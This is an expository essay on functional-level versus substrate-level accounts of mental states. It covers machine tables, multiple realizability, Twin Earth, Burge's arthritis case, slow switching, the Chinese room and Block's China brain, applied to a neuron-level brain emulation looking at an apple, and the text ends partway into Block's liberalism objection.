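# Functional-level and substrate-level accounts of mental states: can a formal description fix a mind's state?

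## The question and the terms needed to answer it

In the philosophy of mind, functional-level and substrate-level accounts are rival answers to the question of what makes a mental state the state it is. Functionalism, the main functional-level account, holds that a pain or a belief is what it is because of its causal relations to inputs, outputs and other states. On a substrate view, a system's mental states also depend partly on what it is made of, or how it physically works below the level of those causal relations. The difference does not matter for most ordinary purposes, because human brains are similar in both causal pattern and chemistry, but it begins to matter when the same causal pattern occurs in a different material.

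Suppose a person is looking at a red apple, and a computer (the emulation) reproduces that person's brain neuron by neuron. The computer's memory holds a record for each neuron and a number for the strength of each connection, and its program updates the records as the neurons themselves would change. A camera supplies the signals that the person's brain gets from the eyes. If the copy has no errors at this level of detail, one formal description fits both systems. A formal description specifies a system's states and the rules that take one state to the next, but not the material the system is made of. Does the emulation believe that there is an apple in front of it? Does red look to it the way red looks to the person? The first question is about content, which is what a thought is about and how it represents that thing. The second is about experience, also called phenomenal consciousness,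 which is what it is like for the subject to be in a state. Someone could answer yes to one question and no to the other.

A principle that derives a system's mental states from some description of the system would settle both questions. Interviewing the emulation would not, because it will give the person's answers regardless of what produces them. Examining the hardware would not help either, since everyone already agrees that it contains chips. The best-known candidate for such a principle came from the theory of very simple machines.

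### A drinks machine with two states

Ned Block's *Troubles with Functionalism* illustrates the idea with a machine that sells Coke for ten cents and takes nickels (five cents) and dimes (ten cents). The machine has two internal states, S1 and S2.

| | In S1 | In S2 |
|---|---|---|
| A nickel goes in | No output; go to S2 | A Coke; go to S1 |
| A dime goes in | A Coke; stay in S1 | A Coke and a nickel; go to S1 |

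This is a finite-state automaton, an abstract machine with a finite list of states and a table showing the next state and output for each combination of current state and input. The table defines S2 only by its transitions. A nickel takes the machine from S1 to S2, and either coin then produces a Coke and returns the machine to S1. The table does not describe S2 as "five cents in credit", as a customer would.

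One way to build the machine is to put a hinged arm inside the coin chute and let S1 be the arm's raised position. The first nickel pushes the arm down and does nothing else. A second nickel rolls over the lowered arm onto a lever, which drops a can and pushes the arm back up. A dime, being smaller, falls through a side slot straight onto the lever. If the arm is down, it also holds open a tube of change, so a nickel comes out with the can. Another way is to use a coin sensor, a chip with a single memory cell, and two motors. Low voltage in the cell is S1, high voltage is S2, and a few logic gates start the right motor and reset the cell. Both machines satisfy all four squares of the table, though S1 is the position of a piece of metal in one and a voltage in the other. Block (2007), in *What Is Functionalism?*, an essay first printed in 1980, adds that the parts could even be scattered over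 the world and communicate by radio.

Each of these devices implements the table. Implementation is the relation between a physical system and a computation that it carries out, and it requires more than a run of correct outputs. *What is functionalism?* (Block, 1996) requires that the device also satisfy the table's counterfactuals. For example, if the customer had put in a dime instead of a nickel, the device would have done what the table specifies for a dime.

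The table also yields an explicit definition of S1, one that mentions coins and Cokes but neither arms nor voltages. A machine is in S1 when it has some property P, and there is some property Q, such that P and Q stand to each other and to the coins and Cokes as the four squares require of S1 and S2. The same device works for any psychological theory. Write the theory as T, with its mental terms, inputs I and outputs O. Replace each mental term by a variable, so that F₁₇, say, stands where "pain" stood. Then:

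x is in pain ⇔ ∃F₁ … ∃Fₙ [ T(F₁ … Fₙ; I₁ … Iₖ; O₁ … Oₘ) and x has F₁₇ ]

Philosophers call a sentence with its theoretical terms replaced in this way a Ramsey sentence. In Block's toy theory, skin damage causes pain, pain causes worry and a cry of "ouch", and worry causes a wrinkled brow. On that theory, being in pain means being in the first of two states, where skin damage causes the first state, the first causes the second and a cry of "ouch", and the second causes a wrinkled brow.

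Functionalists claim that, given some far richer theory, a definition of this form captures everything that makes a state pain, though none of them thinks that a Coke machine desires dimes. Block himself thinks such a definition leaves something out, and he argues that functionalism implies that some systems without minds have them.

### What Putnam claimed in 1960 and in 1967

Hilary Putnam brought such tables into the philosophy of mind in two steps, which later summaries tend to merge. His 1960 paper drew an analogy between a person's mental states and the states of a Turing machine, Alan Turing's abstract model of a computing device. According to *Functionalism, machines, and incorrigibility* (2014), the paper also explained how a machine could match the "privacy" of the mental, the fact that people don't need to find out that they are in pain. Putnam did not accept that mental states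 are table states, only that they are like them. Piccinini's *The Mind as Neural Software?* explains that he held back because the mind might not be causally closed. For example, a stroke or a drug can change what a person thinks next without being an input that any table lists.

*The nature of mental states*, published in 1967 and reprinted in Putnam (1975), proposes as an empirical hypothesis that pain is identical to a functional state of the whole organism. The machines are now probabilistic automata. For each state Sᵢ and each complete set of sensory inputs I, the table gives the probability of each next state, p(Sⱼ | Sᵢ, I), and of each motor output, p(O | Sᵢ, I). The drinks machine is the special case in which every probability is 0 or 1. Putnam defines a "Description" of a system as a true statement that the system has distinct states related as some such table specifies. The table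 is the system's functional organisation relative to that Description.

The hypothesis has four clauses:

1. Every organism that can feel pain is a probabilistic automaton.
2. It has at least one Description of the right kind.
3. It has no parts that separately have Descriptions of that kind.
4. For each such Description there is a subset of the sensory inputs, and the organism is in pain exactly when some of its inputs fall in that subset.

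Putnam admits that the first clause is empty, since everything is a probabilistic automaton under some Description. The third keeps a swarm of bees from counting as a single sufferer. The account depends mostly on the second, which he only sketches. He says the organisation should include something like a ranking of preferences, something like learning from experience, and sensors that normally signal damage to the body.

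Clause 4 makes pain a matter of receiving certain inputs while organised in a certain way, which is not quite the same as occupying one column of the table. That may be why Block writes that Putnam "came close" to identifying mental states with table states, whereas Piccinini holds that he did identify them. On both readings, the person and the emulation are in the same state, given the same organisation and corresponding inputs. However, Putnam assumes that the physical make-up of the sense organs and motor organs is already specified, and leaves only the states and inputs to the table. Read strictly, his formal description therefore includes constraints on those organs, so an emulation with a camera in place of eyes does not automatically qualify.

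### Why functionalism displaced its rivals

Behaviourism, one of functionalism's two established competitors, identifies a mental state with a disposition to behave. On this view, wanting an ice cream is being disposed to take one when it is offered, other things being equal. The problem, as Block explains, is that these "other things" include other mental states, so the definition of one mental state depends on others. A person who wants an ice cream will not take it if he believes it is a tube of axle grease, or if he wants even more to lose weight. Putnam had added the example of a community of perfect actors, who feel pain yet have every disposition that goes with not feeling it. The converse case, perfect pretenders who have the dispositions of people in pain but feel none, raises the same problem.

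Putnam accepts that people tell from behaviour that others are in pain, but he denies that this helps the behaviourist. People can also tell that a stove is hot without measuring the energy of its molecules, even though heat is molecular energy.

Functionalism keeps the link between mental states and behaviour, but it treats mental states as real inner causes and includes their effects on one another. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2011) illustrate the contrast with a mousetrap and a vending machine. The mousetrap is a behavioural kind because anything that catches mice is a mousetrap, whatever its inner organisation. A vending machine of a given design must also have inner states that lead to one another in the right way. According to functionalism, two systems could therefore behave identically and still differ in mind, but the person and the emulation share more than their behaviour.

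The other competitor identified each type of mental state with a type of brain state, as physics identifies temperature with mean molecular kinetic energy. Putnam defended this proposal against philosophers who called it meaningless, but he thought it was probably false. His reason, multiple realizability, is the argument that persuaded people. A brain-state theorist has to find a physical-chemical state that is possible in the brain of every creature that can feel pain, whether mammal, reptile or octopus, and physically impossible in any creature that cannot. Laws of nature must also guarantee the same state in any extraterrestrial capable of pain. The theorist has to do this for every mental state, so if "hungry" applies to both a person and an octopus, and the chemistry differs, the theory has failed. Putnam allows that evolution might have arrived at one chemistry of pain everywhere,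 much as it produced nearly identical eyes in octopuses and mammals, but he considers this a very ambitious hope. The functional hypothesis requires less, since people already identify hunger and thirst across species by their causes and effects.

The argument needs the claim that no physical property is common to all and only the devices in S1. Block warns that it isn't enough for the same table to run on wood, metal or glass, because objects made of these materials can still share a physical property such as temperature. Nobody has proved the claim, but Block holds that the burden of proof lies on whoever thinks there is such a property. Jaegwon Kim objected that two nervous systems may differ under one physical classification and agree under another. Kim and David Lewis also proposed that pain might be one brain state in people and a different one in dogs. Block replies that this leaves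 unanswered what the two states have in common that makes both of them pain.

The argument shows less about the emulation than its reputation suggests. The octopus is evidence that pain can occur in different kinds of living nervous system, but not that it can occur in silicon. A defender of a biological view, on which minds need living chemistry, can accept everything Putnam wrote about molluscs. The argument is also compatible with every pain being a physical event, since it concerns only what makes all of them pains. It is even compatible with souls because, as Putnam noted, a body with a soul could satisfy a machine table too.

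### Functionalism does not entail computationalism

Many readers took functionalism to be the view that the mind is a computer program, because its founding examples were automata. Piccinini distinguishes functionalism, the thesis that the mind is the functional organisation of the brain or of anything functionally equivalent to it, from computationalism, the thesis that this organisation is computational. Neither entails the other. The causal relations that make a state pain might not be computations, and pain might essentially be a kind of tissue state even if the brain's organisation is entirely computational. As an example of the confusion, Piccinini cites Paul Churchland's 2005 argument that functionalism is false because brains do not compute in the way Turing machines do. That argument works only if functionalism entails that brains compute in that way.

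Together the two theses make computational functionalism: the relations that matter are computational, so carrying out the right computation is enough for the mental state. Piccinini points out that this can still be a very weak claim. If mental states are computational only because everything is computational under some description, the thesis doesn't distinguish minds from anything else. The slogan that the mind is the software of the brain is also ambiguous, because many computing mechanisms have no software. The drinks machine with the hinged arm follows its table without storing it anywhere. The emulation does run a stored program, but that alone is no reason to think that the brain it copies runs one.

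Eric Schwitzgebel's *Bare Functionalism Versus Digital Computational Functionalism* distinguishes three versions of functionalism. Bare functionalism holds only that causal relations to stimuli, behaviour and other mental states determine a mental state. It may require the stimuli and behaviour to be concrete. A bare functionalist can therefore agree with John Searle's objection that a computer model of a hurricane gets nobody wet, and say that there is no pain without a tendency actually to scream and pull away. Computational functionalism accepts any inputs and outputs, provided the right computation connects them. Digital computational functionalism adds that this computation is digital.

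A robot that handles real turkeys, and whose inner states affect one another partly through causal processes that are not computations, could satisfy the bare view without satisfying the computational one. A device that carried out the right computation in continuously varying voltages would satisfy the computational view but not the digital one. The emulation, which runs on an ordinary computer, is a candidate on the digital view. It would remain one if it had no camera or body and received only a simulated apple, though a bare functionalist who insists on real apples may reject it. A commenter under Schwitzgebel's post doubted that the distinction between the computational and digital views will hold, arguing that a digital machine can approximate an analog one to any degree. The reply has some force, but it holds only if approximating a process closely enough preserves whatever in the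 process mattered. It also does not refute Schwitzgebel's main point, which is that functionalism alone does not imply that a digital computer could be conscious.

### Supervenience, and two strengths of "fix"

To say that a formal description fixes a mental state is to make a claim of supervenience. A supervenes on B when there can be no difference in A without a difference in B. Let F(x) be the formal description true of a system x, including which state x is in, and let M(x) be its mental state. The claim is then, for any two systems x and y:

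F(x) = F(y) → M(x) = M(y)

The implication holds only from F to M, so a person and an octopus may both be hungry although their tables differ. A single pair with the same F and different M would refute the formula. Many philosophers accept, at least for experience, a weaker formula with the complete physical state P(x) in place of F(x). Functional-level and substrate views disagree over whether F is also enough to determine M.

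F also depends on the chosen level, or grain, of description, which is how finely the description divides the system into parts and states. The same brain can be described in terms of regions, neurons or molecules. Two systems are functional isomorphs when they share a functional organisation at a stated grain and are in corresponding states. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) grant that experience supervenes on organisation and treat the grain as the open question. They set out five levels, from behaviour through computation and physical causal structure to the whole organism and its interactions with its environment.

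David Chalmers holds that a system's pattern of causal interaction, abstracted from the make-up of its parts, is enough for a mind. Piccinini objects with a dilemma that applies to any choice of grain. A pattern fine enough to capture everything that causes the system's behaviour will also capture digestion and combustion, so minds are not special. If the pattern is coarse enough to leave digestion out, there is no evident reason why it should capture all of a mental state. Chalmers thinks that mental properties, unlike digestion, consist only in such a pattern, but that is a substantive claim about minds and needs its own argument.

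"Fix" also has a strong and a weak sense. In the strong sense, no two possible systems that share the description can differ in mental state, whatever the laws of nature. Philosophers call this logical or metaphysical necessity. In the weak sense, this need hold only under the laws of our world. Putnam's remarks on identity illustrate the difference. If light were only correlated with electromagnetic radiation, we could still ask why the light accompanies the radiation. If light is the radiation, that question does not arise. Likewise, if seeing red is a functional state, then no possible system has one without the other, on the usual view that true identities hold necessarily. If instead a law of nature ties the experience to the functional state, a system under other laws might have the state without the experience. A dualist, who holds that experience is something over and above the physical,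 can accept that law and conclude that the actual emulation sees red. The weak sense is enough for a verdict on actual machines, and an argument that a functional duplicate without experience is conceivable does not count against a claim made in that sense.

### How philosophers divide

The most recent PhilPapers survey of philosophers, from 2020, offered a choice of five views of consciousness. PhilPeople's *Survey Results* gives these shares for the 1,020 respondents.

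| View of consciousness | Accept or lean towards | Chose this view alone |
|---|---|---|
| Functionalism | 33.04% | 29.51% |
| Dualism | 21.96% | 20.00% |
| Identity theory | 13.33% | 11.47% |
| Panpsychism (experience is present throughout nature) | 7.55% | 6.08% |
| Eliminativism (there is no such thing) | 4.51% | 3.82% |
| Other | 29.12% | |

Functionalism was the most popular answer, chosen by a third of respondents, but nearly as many chose "other". The question did not distinguish bare from computational functionalism, so that third includes people who would deny that the emulation experiences red. Not all dualists belong on the opposite side either, because a law of nature could link experience to functional organization.

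The figures on zombies, imagined physical duplicates of people with no experience at all, bear on the strong sense of "fix". Of 1,610 respondents, 24% held that zombies are metaphysically possible. If they are, even a complete physical description doesn't fix experience in that sense, and neither does a formal one. A little over half held that zombies are impossible or inconceivable. Another question asked whether a person survives when a digital emulation replaces their brain, and 27% of 1,016 respondents said the person survives while 54% said the person dies. This question is the closest to the apple case, but it is about personal identity, and someone could think that the emulation has experiences but is a new person. On whether some future AI systems will be conscious, 39% leaned towards yes and 27% towards no.

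For a particular pair of systems, the judgement goes in this order:

1. Name the kind of mental state: a thought with a content, or an experience.
2. Choose the level of description at which the two systems have to match.
3. Check that each physical system carries that description out, including what it would have done with other inputs.
4. Change the physics while the description stays true, and ask whether the mental state could change with it, even unnoticed.

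## Whether a formal description fixes what a thought is about

The person looking at the red apple believes that there is an apple on the table. If a formal description fixes content, the emulation believes it too. In the 1970s, philosophers began to doubt that any formal description fixes content because of two thought experiments about pairs of thinkers who share far more than a program.

### Twin Earth

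Eight years after proposing that pain is a functional state, Putnam (1975) asked in *The meaning of 'meaning'* whether a speaker's narrow psychological state settles what the speaker's words refer to. A state is narrow if a subject can be in it without any other individual existing, and wide if not. Jealousy in the ordinary sense is wide, because nobody can be jealous of a rival who does not exist. Seeing an apple is also wide, but seeming to see one is narrow.

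Putnam imagines a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes and taps is a compound with a long formula, which he shortens to XYZ, instead of H₂O. At normal temperatures and pressures nobody can tell XYZ from water, and it quenches thirst just as well. The inhabitants speak English and call it "water". The year is 1750, when no chemist on either planet could have identified the liquid. Oscar₁ lives on Earth, and Oscar₂ is his counterpart on Twin Earth, an exact duplicate in appearance, feelings and interior monologue. Although their narrow states match, Oscar₁ refers to H₂O when he says "water", and Oscar₂ refers to XYZ.

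The argument depends on the claim that Oscar₁'s word already excluded XYZ in 1750, even though he would have called a glass of it "water". Putnam argues that people use such words for whatever is the same liquid as the samples around them, and that finding out whether something is the same liquid can take a long scientific investigation. Oscar₁ would therefore have been mistaken about XYZ, and a chemist a century later could have corrected the mistake. Some philosophers reject this because they think "water" in 1750 simply meant the clear, drinkable liquid in lakes.

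Human bodies are mostly water, so the two Oscars cannot be exact duplicates, but Putnam has other examples that avoid this problem. On a different Twin Earth, people make their pots out of molybdenum and call it "aluminum". He also admits that he can't tell an elm from a beech and that his concepts of the two are exactly the same, although his word "elm" refers only to elms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge* (2013) gives an everyday case. British and American speakers use "chicory" and "endive" with swapped meanings, so a Briton and an American who know nothing about salad greens could be internally alike in every relevant respect and still refer to different plants when they praise "chicory".

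Putnam's conclusion was about the meanings of words, but according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language*, Colin McGinn and Tyler Burge soon noted that it extends to the contents of thoughts. Oscar₁'s belief that water is wet is about H₂O, while Oscar₂ has no beliefs about H₂O. Externalism is the view that surroundings help determine content in this way.

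### Arthritis in the thigh

On Twin Earth, the physical surroundings differ. Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, reaches a similar result by changing only how other people use a word.

In the first step, a man has many ordinary beliefs about arthritis. He thinks he has had it for years, that it is worse in his wrists than his ankles, and that arthritis is better than liver cancer. He also wrongly thinks it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him this is impossible because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The man is surprised, but he gives up the belief and asks what might be wrong with his thigh.

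In the second step, Burge imagines that the man had instead lived in a community where doctors and dictionaries also use "arthritis" for various other rheumatoid ailments, including the one in his thigh. Until he speaks to the doctor, his physiology, his experiences and the words he hears and says are the same as in the first step.

The third step is an interpretation of the second. In the imagined community nobody uses the word "arthritis" to mean arthritis, and it is hard to see how the man could have learned the concept. So he doesn't believe that he has arthritis in his thigh. He uses the same words to express a different belief, and that belief may well be true.

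Burge holds constant the man's dispositions to behave and any sequence of inner states, described without mentioning their contents, that led from his inputs to his outputs. A machine table of the kind Putnam proposed describes such a sequence, so the case is a direct counterexample to the claim that an inner functional description fixes content. A more detailed inner description would not fix it either, because the man's physical history inside the skin is also the same in both cases. Frances Egan, in *Must Psychology Be Individualistic*, states Burge's conclusion as the claim that the contents of attitudes do not supervene on states of the individual that can be specified without mentioning content.

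The man accepts his doctor's correction, as people usually do, which suggests that he meant the same condition as everyone else and was wrong about it. This counts against the obvious reply that he has his own concept, which covers thighs, and so has the same true belief in both communities. If he had been using a private concept, the dictionary would have given him no reason to change his mind, and he could have said that he did have arthritis in his sense of the word.

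None of this implies that thoughts are outside the head. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Burge's *Foundations of Mind* points out that a content can be in the head even though external reality helps determine which content it is. Donald Davidson discussed a comparison with sunburn, which is in the skin, although skin in exactly the same condition from another cause is not sunburned.

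The examples do not support a substrate view of the brain either. The two Oscars have the same formal description and, apart from the water in their bodies, the same chemistry, yet their thoughts differ in content. If this shows that a shared program does not guarantee a shared thought, it also shows that shared neurons do not.

### A change that reflection cannot detect

The Oscars are two people, but in a 1988 paper Burge considered one person who moves between the planets without knowing it. Suppose someone takes Oscar to Twin Earth in his sleep. When he asks for "water" on the first morning, he still means H₂O, because all his past dealings were with H₂O. But as he goes on drinking XYZ and talking about it with people who have never encountered anything else, his word gradually comes to refer to XYZ, and what his thoughts are about changes too. Philosophers call this slow switching, and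 most externalists accept that it would happen if he stayed long enough.

Oscar would not notice the change by reflecting on his own thoughts, though he could discover it by learning some chemistry or meeting his kidnappers. The course notes *Burge on 'basic self-knowledge'* (2004) quote Burge's remark that the person would have "no signs of the differences in his thoughts".

Oscar's inner states change during those years as he goes on learning. To isolate the effect of the move, we can compare him with a counterpart who stayed on Earth and had the same sensations and inner states throughout. The same formal description fits both histories, but by the end the two men are thinking about different liquids. This is the clearest known case of a physical difference that changes a mental state without the subject being able to detect it, though the difference is in the lakes rather than the brain,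 and the mental state is a thought rather than an experience.

Paul Boghossian's *Content and Self-Knowledge* (1989) distinguishes two versions of the story. In the usual version, the new concepts replace the old ones. In the other, the traveller ends up with both, and Boghossian points out that it is then hard to say what makes a given thought about one thing rather than another. The two thoughts have the same functional role, wording and feel, and the traveller's current location doesn't settle what each is about either. If this version is coherent, two thoughts in one head could have identical roles but different contents.

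### Whether people could still know their own thoughts

Some philosophers take slow switching as a reason to reject externalism. They argue that people normally know what they are thinking without looking for evidence, so a theory that requires Oscar to do chemistry to find out what he is thinking must be false.

In Boghossian's analogy, a man can know that he has a dime in his hand without checking for forgeries. But if there is a lot of counterfeit money in the area, he has to rule out that the coin is a fake, even if he has never heard of the forgeries. The switched traveller likewise has to rule out that he is thinking about the other liquid, and he can't do that without evidence about his surroundings, which he does not have. Boghossian presents this result as a paradox that he does not know how to solve, and does not conclude that people are ignorant of their own minds.

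Burge's answer relies on judgements such as "I am thinking, with this very thought, that water is wet." Nobody can make this judgement without thinking that water is wet, so it is true whenever someone makes it. On Twin Earth, the same words would express a judgement about XYZ, and the thought it describes would be about XYZ too, so the traveller is right on both planets. Philosophers who accept this or a similar answer are called compatibilists, because they think externalism is compatible with direct knowledge of one's own thoughts.

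Boghossian objects that such judgements make up a small part of self-knowledge. A person can judge that he fears something without fearing it, and can be wrong about what he was thinking a moment ago. Boghossian also objects that if the traveller learns about the switches tomorrow, he will not be able to say whether today's thought was about water or its twin. By stipulation he has forgotten nothing, so Boghossian concludes that he never knew.

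The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several compatibilist replies to the memory argument. One is that people can lose knowledge without forgetting anything. A driver who knows there is a barn nearby may stop knowing it when he enters a county full of fake barn fronts, although his memory is as good as before. Burge holds that a properly working memory preserves the old content, so the traveller still knows what he thought. In early work, Peter Ludlow proposed that the contents of memories change with the surroundings, so the traveller can lose knowledge even though nothing has gone wrong in his brain.

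However, compatibilists usually concede that the traveller lacks comparative knowledge. He may know that he is thinking that water is wet, but he can't tell by reflection that this thought differs from the one he would have had on the other planet. Both sides accept that, if externalism is true, content can change without any sign of the change. That agreement matters more here than their dispute over whether a person who can't detect the change knows his thought.

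Boghossian argues that the difficulty about self-knowledge arises even if inner functional role fixes content, so it is no reason to prefer that view to an externalist one. On the functional view, a thought is about water rather than gin because of what tends to cause it and what it tends to cause. But nobody can discover a thought's causal role just by inspecting it. He compares thoughts to coins of identical metal, size and design whose value depends on the mint that produced them, so that looking at a coin would not reveal what it is worth.

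### Narrow content and wider descriptions

The two Oscars obviously have something in common. Both go to the tap when they are thirsty, and it would be strange if psychology had to explain this differently on each planet. Many philosophers have therefore proposed that, besides the wide content that differs between the Oscars, a thought has a narrow content that does not depend on its surroundings. One version treats narrow content as a function, in the mathematical sense, from environments to wide contents. Writing N(x) for the narrow content of x's thought and E(x) for x's environment:

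wide content of x's thought = N(x) applied to E(x)

Oscar₁ and Oscar₂ have the same N. N gives a thought about H₂O when applied to Earth and a thought about XYZ when applied to Twin Earth.

Slow switching shows that E must include Oscar's past dealings with H₂O as well as his current location, because on his first morning on Twin Earth he is still thinking about H₂O. Putnam's elm and beech example raises another problem. If his concepts of the two trees had the same narrow content, the same environment should give the same tree for both. A defender of narrow content can answer that the concepts differ slightly, because one is roughly "the tree that people call 'elm'" and the other "the tree that people call 'beech'". That seems right, but it makes narrow content rather thin. Narrow content also has no truth value without an environment, because whether the apple on the table is ripe depends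 on the apple, and N alone doesn't determine which apple the thought is about.

An inner formal description could fix at most narrow content, which is defined only as content that does not depend on the thinker's surroundings. It might not fix even that, because the definition leaves open whether narrow content depends on what the thinker is made of. A defender of a substrate view could accept narrow content and hold that only thinkers made of living tissue have it.

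The other response is to keep functionalism and extend the description outwards. The inputs in a mental state's causal role can be things in the world, such as H₂O in a glass, rather than patterns of stimulation at the eyes and tongue, and the outputs can be dealings with those things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces one such idea to Wilfrid Sellars (1954). On this view, a concept gets its content from the inferences in which it occurs, and the objects that prompt those inferences, or in which they end, help define them. Philosophers often call the general approach wide or "long-armed" functionalism. On a wide description, the two Oscars are not functional isomorphs, because different liquids cause their thoughts. The same approach can cover Burge's patient if the description includes the experts to whom he defers.

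To fix what a thought is about, the description has to mention hydrogen and oxygen, and who said what to whom, so it is no longer formal in the full sense. It can still leave out what the thinker is made of. A functionalist can accept everything in Putnam's and Burge's examples, but a computational functionalist cannot if she holds that carrying out the right program is enough for a thought, whatever the program's connections to the world.

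### The Chinese room

Twin Earth suggests that an inner program doesn't determine which liquid a thought is about. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), John Searle argued for the stronger claim that running a program is not enough to make a thought be about anything.

Searle imagines himself locked in a room with a large stock of Chinese symbols and a rulebook in English. He knows no Chinese. People outside pass in more symbols, and the rules tell him which ones to hand back, identifying every symbol by its shape. Unknown to him, the symbols coming in are questions about a story, and the ones going out are answers as good as a native speaker's. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program for answering questions in Chinese, but he understands none of it. Searle later set out the argument roughly as follows:

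1. Programs are formal: their rules apply to symbols by shape, whatever the symbols mean.
2. Minds have contents: thoughts are about things.
3. Following formal rules is not by itself enough for having contents.
4. Therefore, running a program is not by itself enough for having a mind.

Searle's argument is valid, and few people would dispute its second premise, but the first is more open to question. Some philosophers hold that a process counts as a computation only if it operates on representations. Shagrir (2006), in *Why we view the brain as a computer*, argues that content is essential to sorting states and processes into computational types. If so, two systems perform the same computation only if their contents agree in some respects. This would not help anyone who hopes to derive content from computation, since the content would have to come first. Piccinini (2009), in *Computationalism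 in the Philosophy of Mind*, objects that computability theory does not presuppose representation, and that saying which representations matter seems to require a way to identify computations without mentioning content. On Piccinini's account, Searle's first premise stands.

Ordinary computers provide some support for the third premise. Shagrir observes that the states of Deep Junior, a chess program, represent chess positions because people have interpreted them that way, and that people could have interpreted them very differently. Searle himself supports the premise with the Chinese room, and his critics have mostly attacked the inference he draws from it.

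According to the systems reply, the man in the room is only one component, like the processor in a computer, and the whole system of man, rulebook and symbols understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. If someone objects that the man now contains two systems, one for English and one for Chinese, Searle replies that the English one knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only which shape follows which.

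This answer is weaker than it seems. It follows from the set-up that the man doesn't understand Chinese, but the dispute is about whether anything else realised in him does, and his sincere report that he understands nothing can't settle that. Similarly, no single neuron of a Chinese speaker understands Chinese, but nobody concludes that the speaker doesn't. However, the systems reply gives no positive reason to think that the system understands. As Searle points out in his remark about hamburgers, the system lacks any connection between its symbols and hamburgers.

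The robot reply connects the symbols to the world by putting the computer inside a robot with a camera and arms, so that hamburgers cause its symbols and its symbols cause it to pick up hamburgers. Searle objected that anyone who offers this reply has conceded that manipulating symbols is not enough, because the reply adds causal relations to the outside world. He also argued that he could be inside the robot, receiving symbols that, unknown to him, come from the camera and handing back symbols that drive the motors, and he would still not know what any of them meant.

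The second point has the same defect as his answer to the systems reply, since it again looks for understanding in the man. The first is correct, and it agrees with the lesson of Twin Earth: a program by itself does not fix what its symbols are about. But it counts only against those who thought that the program was enough. A wide functionalist holds that causal relations to hamburgers are part of what it takes to have thoughts about hamburgers, so for her the robot reply is simply the view. Searle's argument does not refute that view unless his second point works. (His later claim that even a wall runs a program is a separate objection, about implementation.)

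### What the emulation is thinking about

Searle also considered a program that reproduces the neural firings of a Chinese speaker, which is very close to the emulation. He replied that it would copy only the formal structure of the firings, and not the brain's causal power to produce thoughts with contents. That is a claim about the substrate, and the Chinese room does not establish it. Twin Earth doesn't test it either, because both Oscars have ordinary brains. What Twin Earth and the arthritis case do rule out is that the inner description fixes wide content without help. With F for the inner formal description, E for surroundings and history, and C for wide content, they leave this weaker claim standing:

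F(x) = F(y) and E(x) = E(y) → C(x) = C(y)

Applying this to the emulation requires knowing where it came from and what its camera is pointing at. Technicians made it by copying a person who had spent years eating apples and talking about them. Its records therefore trace back to apples, and through that person it belongs to a community that uses the word "apple" for them. On the weaker claim, there is a good case that it thinks about apples from the moment it starts. A computer that came to run the same program by chance would have no such history. Davidson described a similar case in 1987, in which lightning turns a dead tree into his exact physical duplicate, and he denied that the duplicate's words would mean anything at first.

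The camera can also affect whether the emulation's thought is true. Suppose the person and the emulation are in separate rooms, each with an identical-looking apple, and each thinks "that apple is ripe". One thought could be true and the other false, but they wouldn't have to differ in content. In *Other Bodies* (1982), Burge discusses a belief that is true of one apple and false of another, and holds that the nature of the mental state is the same although its relations to the environment differ. On his view, the person and the emulation could have the same kind of thought about different apples.

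If the technicians unplug the camera and feed in the signals of a simulated apple, the program runs exactly as before. At first, the emulation presumably still means real apples by "apple", so its belief that there is an apple on the table is false, like a hallucinating person's. After many years among simulated apples, though, it would be in much the same position as the traveller on Twin Earth. An externalist who accepts slow switching then has some reason to say that its word now refers to simulated apples, and that it expresses a true belief when it says "there is an apple on the table".

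## How much of the inner workings the description must include

Even if the emulation has the person's surroundings and history, we must still decide how closely its inner workings must match the person's for both to fit the inner description F. The coarsest useful description records only which signals leave the brain after given signals enter it. The finest records what every physical part does to every other part.

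Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, classify doubts about machine consciousness by three levels taken from the vision scientist David Marr: the mapping from inputs to outputs, the algorithm, and the physical implementation. Bubble sort and merge sort show how the first two levels differ. Bubble sort goes through a list repeatedly and swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order, while merge sort splits the list, sorts the pieces and combines them. Both give the same output for the same input, so a description of the input-output mapping fits both, but a description of the algorithm fits only one. For brains, it helps to add a level between the algorithm and the physical implementation that describes each neuron's state and how it depends on the other neurons.

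| Level | What the description records | What matches the person looking at the apple |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output | The signals that leave the brain after any history of incoming signals | Anything that would respond as the person would |
| Algorithm | The steps that lead from input to output | Anything that takes the same steps, with or without neurons |
| Neuron-level organisation | The state of each neuron and how it depends on the others | The emulation |
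| Physical causal structure | What each physical part does to the others | Another brain, or an artificial one with the right physical connections |

The emulation matches the person at the first three levels. Whether it matches at the fourth depends on its hardware.

Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, orders current positions by how much they require. Behaviourists require only the right dispositions to behave. Input-output functionalists require a natural or artificial brain whose outgoing signals depend on its incoming signals as a human brain's do, whatever happens in between. Mainstream functionalists, whom Pelczar takes to be the majority, also require the right internal wiring. Organicists require a living organism. Pelczar defends input-output functionalism and counts Ned Block among the organicists.

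### Liberalism and chauvinism

In *Troubles with Functionalism*, Block argues that whichever level of description functionalists choose, their theory will be either liberal or chauvinist. A theory is liberal if it ascribes mental states to things that have none, and chauvinist if it denies them to things that have them. Functionalists had accused behaviourism of liberalism and the brain-state theory of chauvinism.

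His example of liberalism is a body that looks human but has a crowd of little men in its hollow head. Nerves from the sense organs switch on lights inside the head, and buttons there operate the nerves to the muscles. A card on the wall shows the current state in some person's machine table, and each little man is responsible for one square of that table. If the card reads G and light 17 comes on, one man presses button 191 and changes the card to M. Together the men carry out the person's table, although none of them needs to know what it is for. In another version, the billion inhabitants of China do the same work by radio for an hour, and satellites display the card. The counterfactuals also hold, because the citizens would have followed other squares if they had received other signals.

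Block thinks there is serious doubt whether it is like anything to be such a system. He grants that a brain also looks like an unpromising place for experience. But people know that they have both brains and experiences, which gives them an overwhelming reason to set aside their doubts about brains. They have no such reason in the case of the little men. He also points out that we can explain the system's screams without pain, since somebody designed it to scream when the person would.

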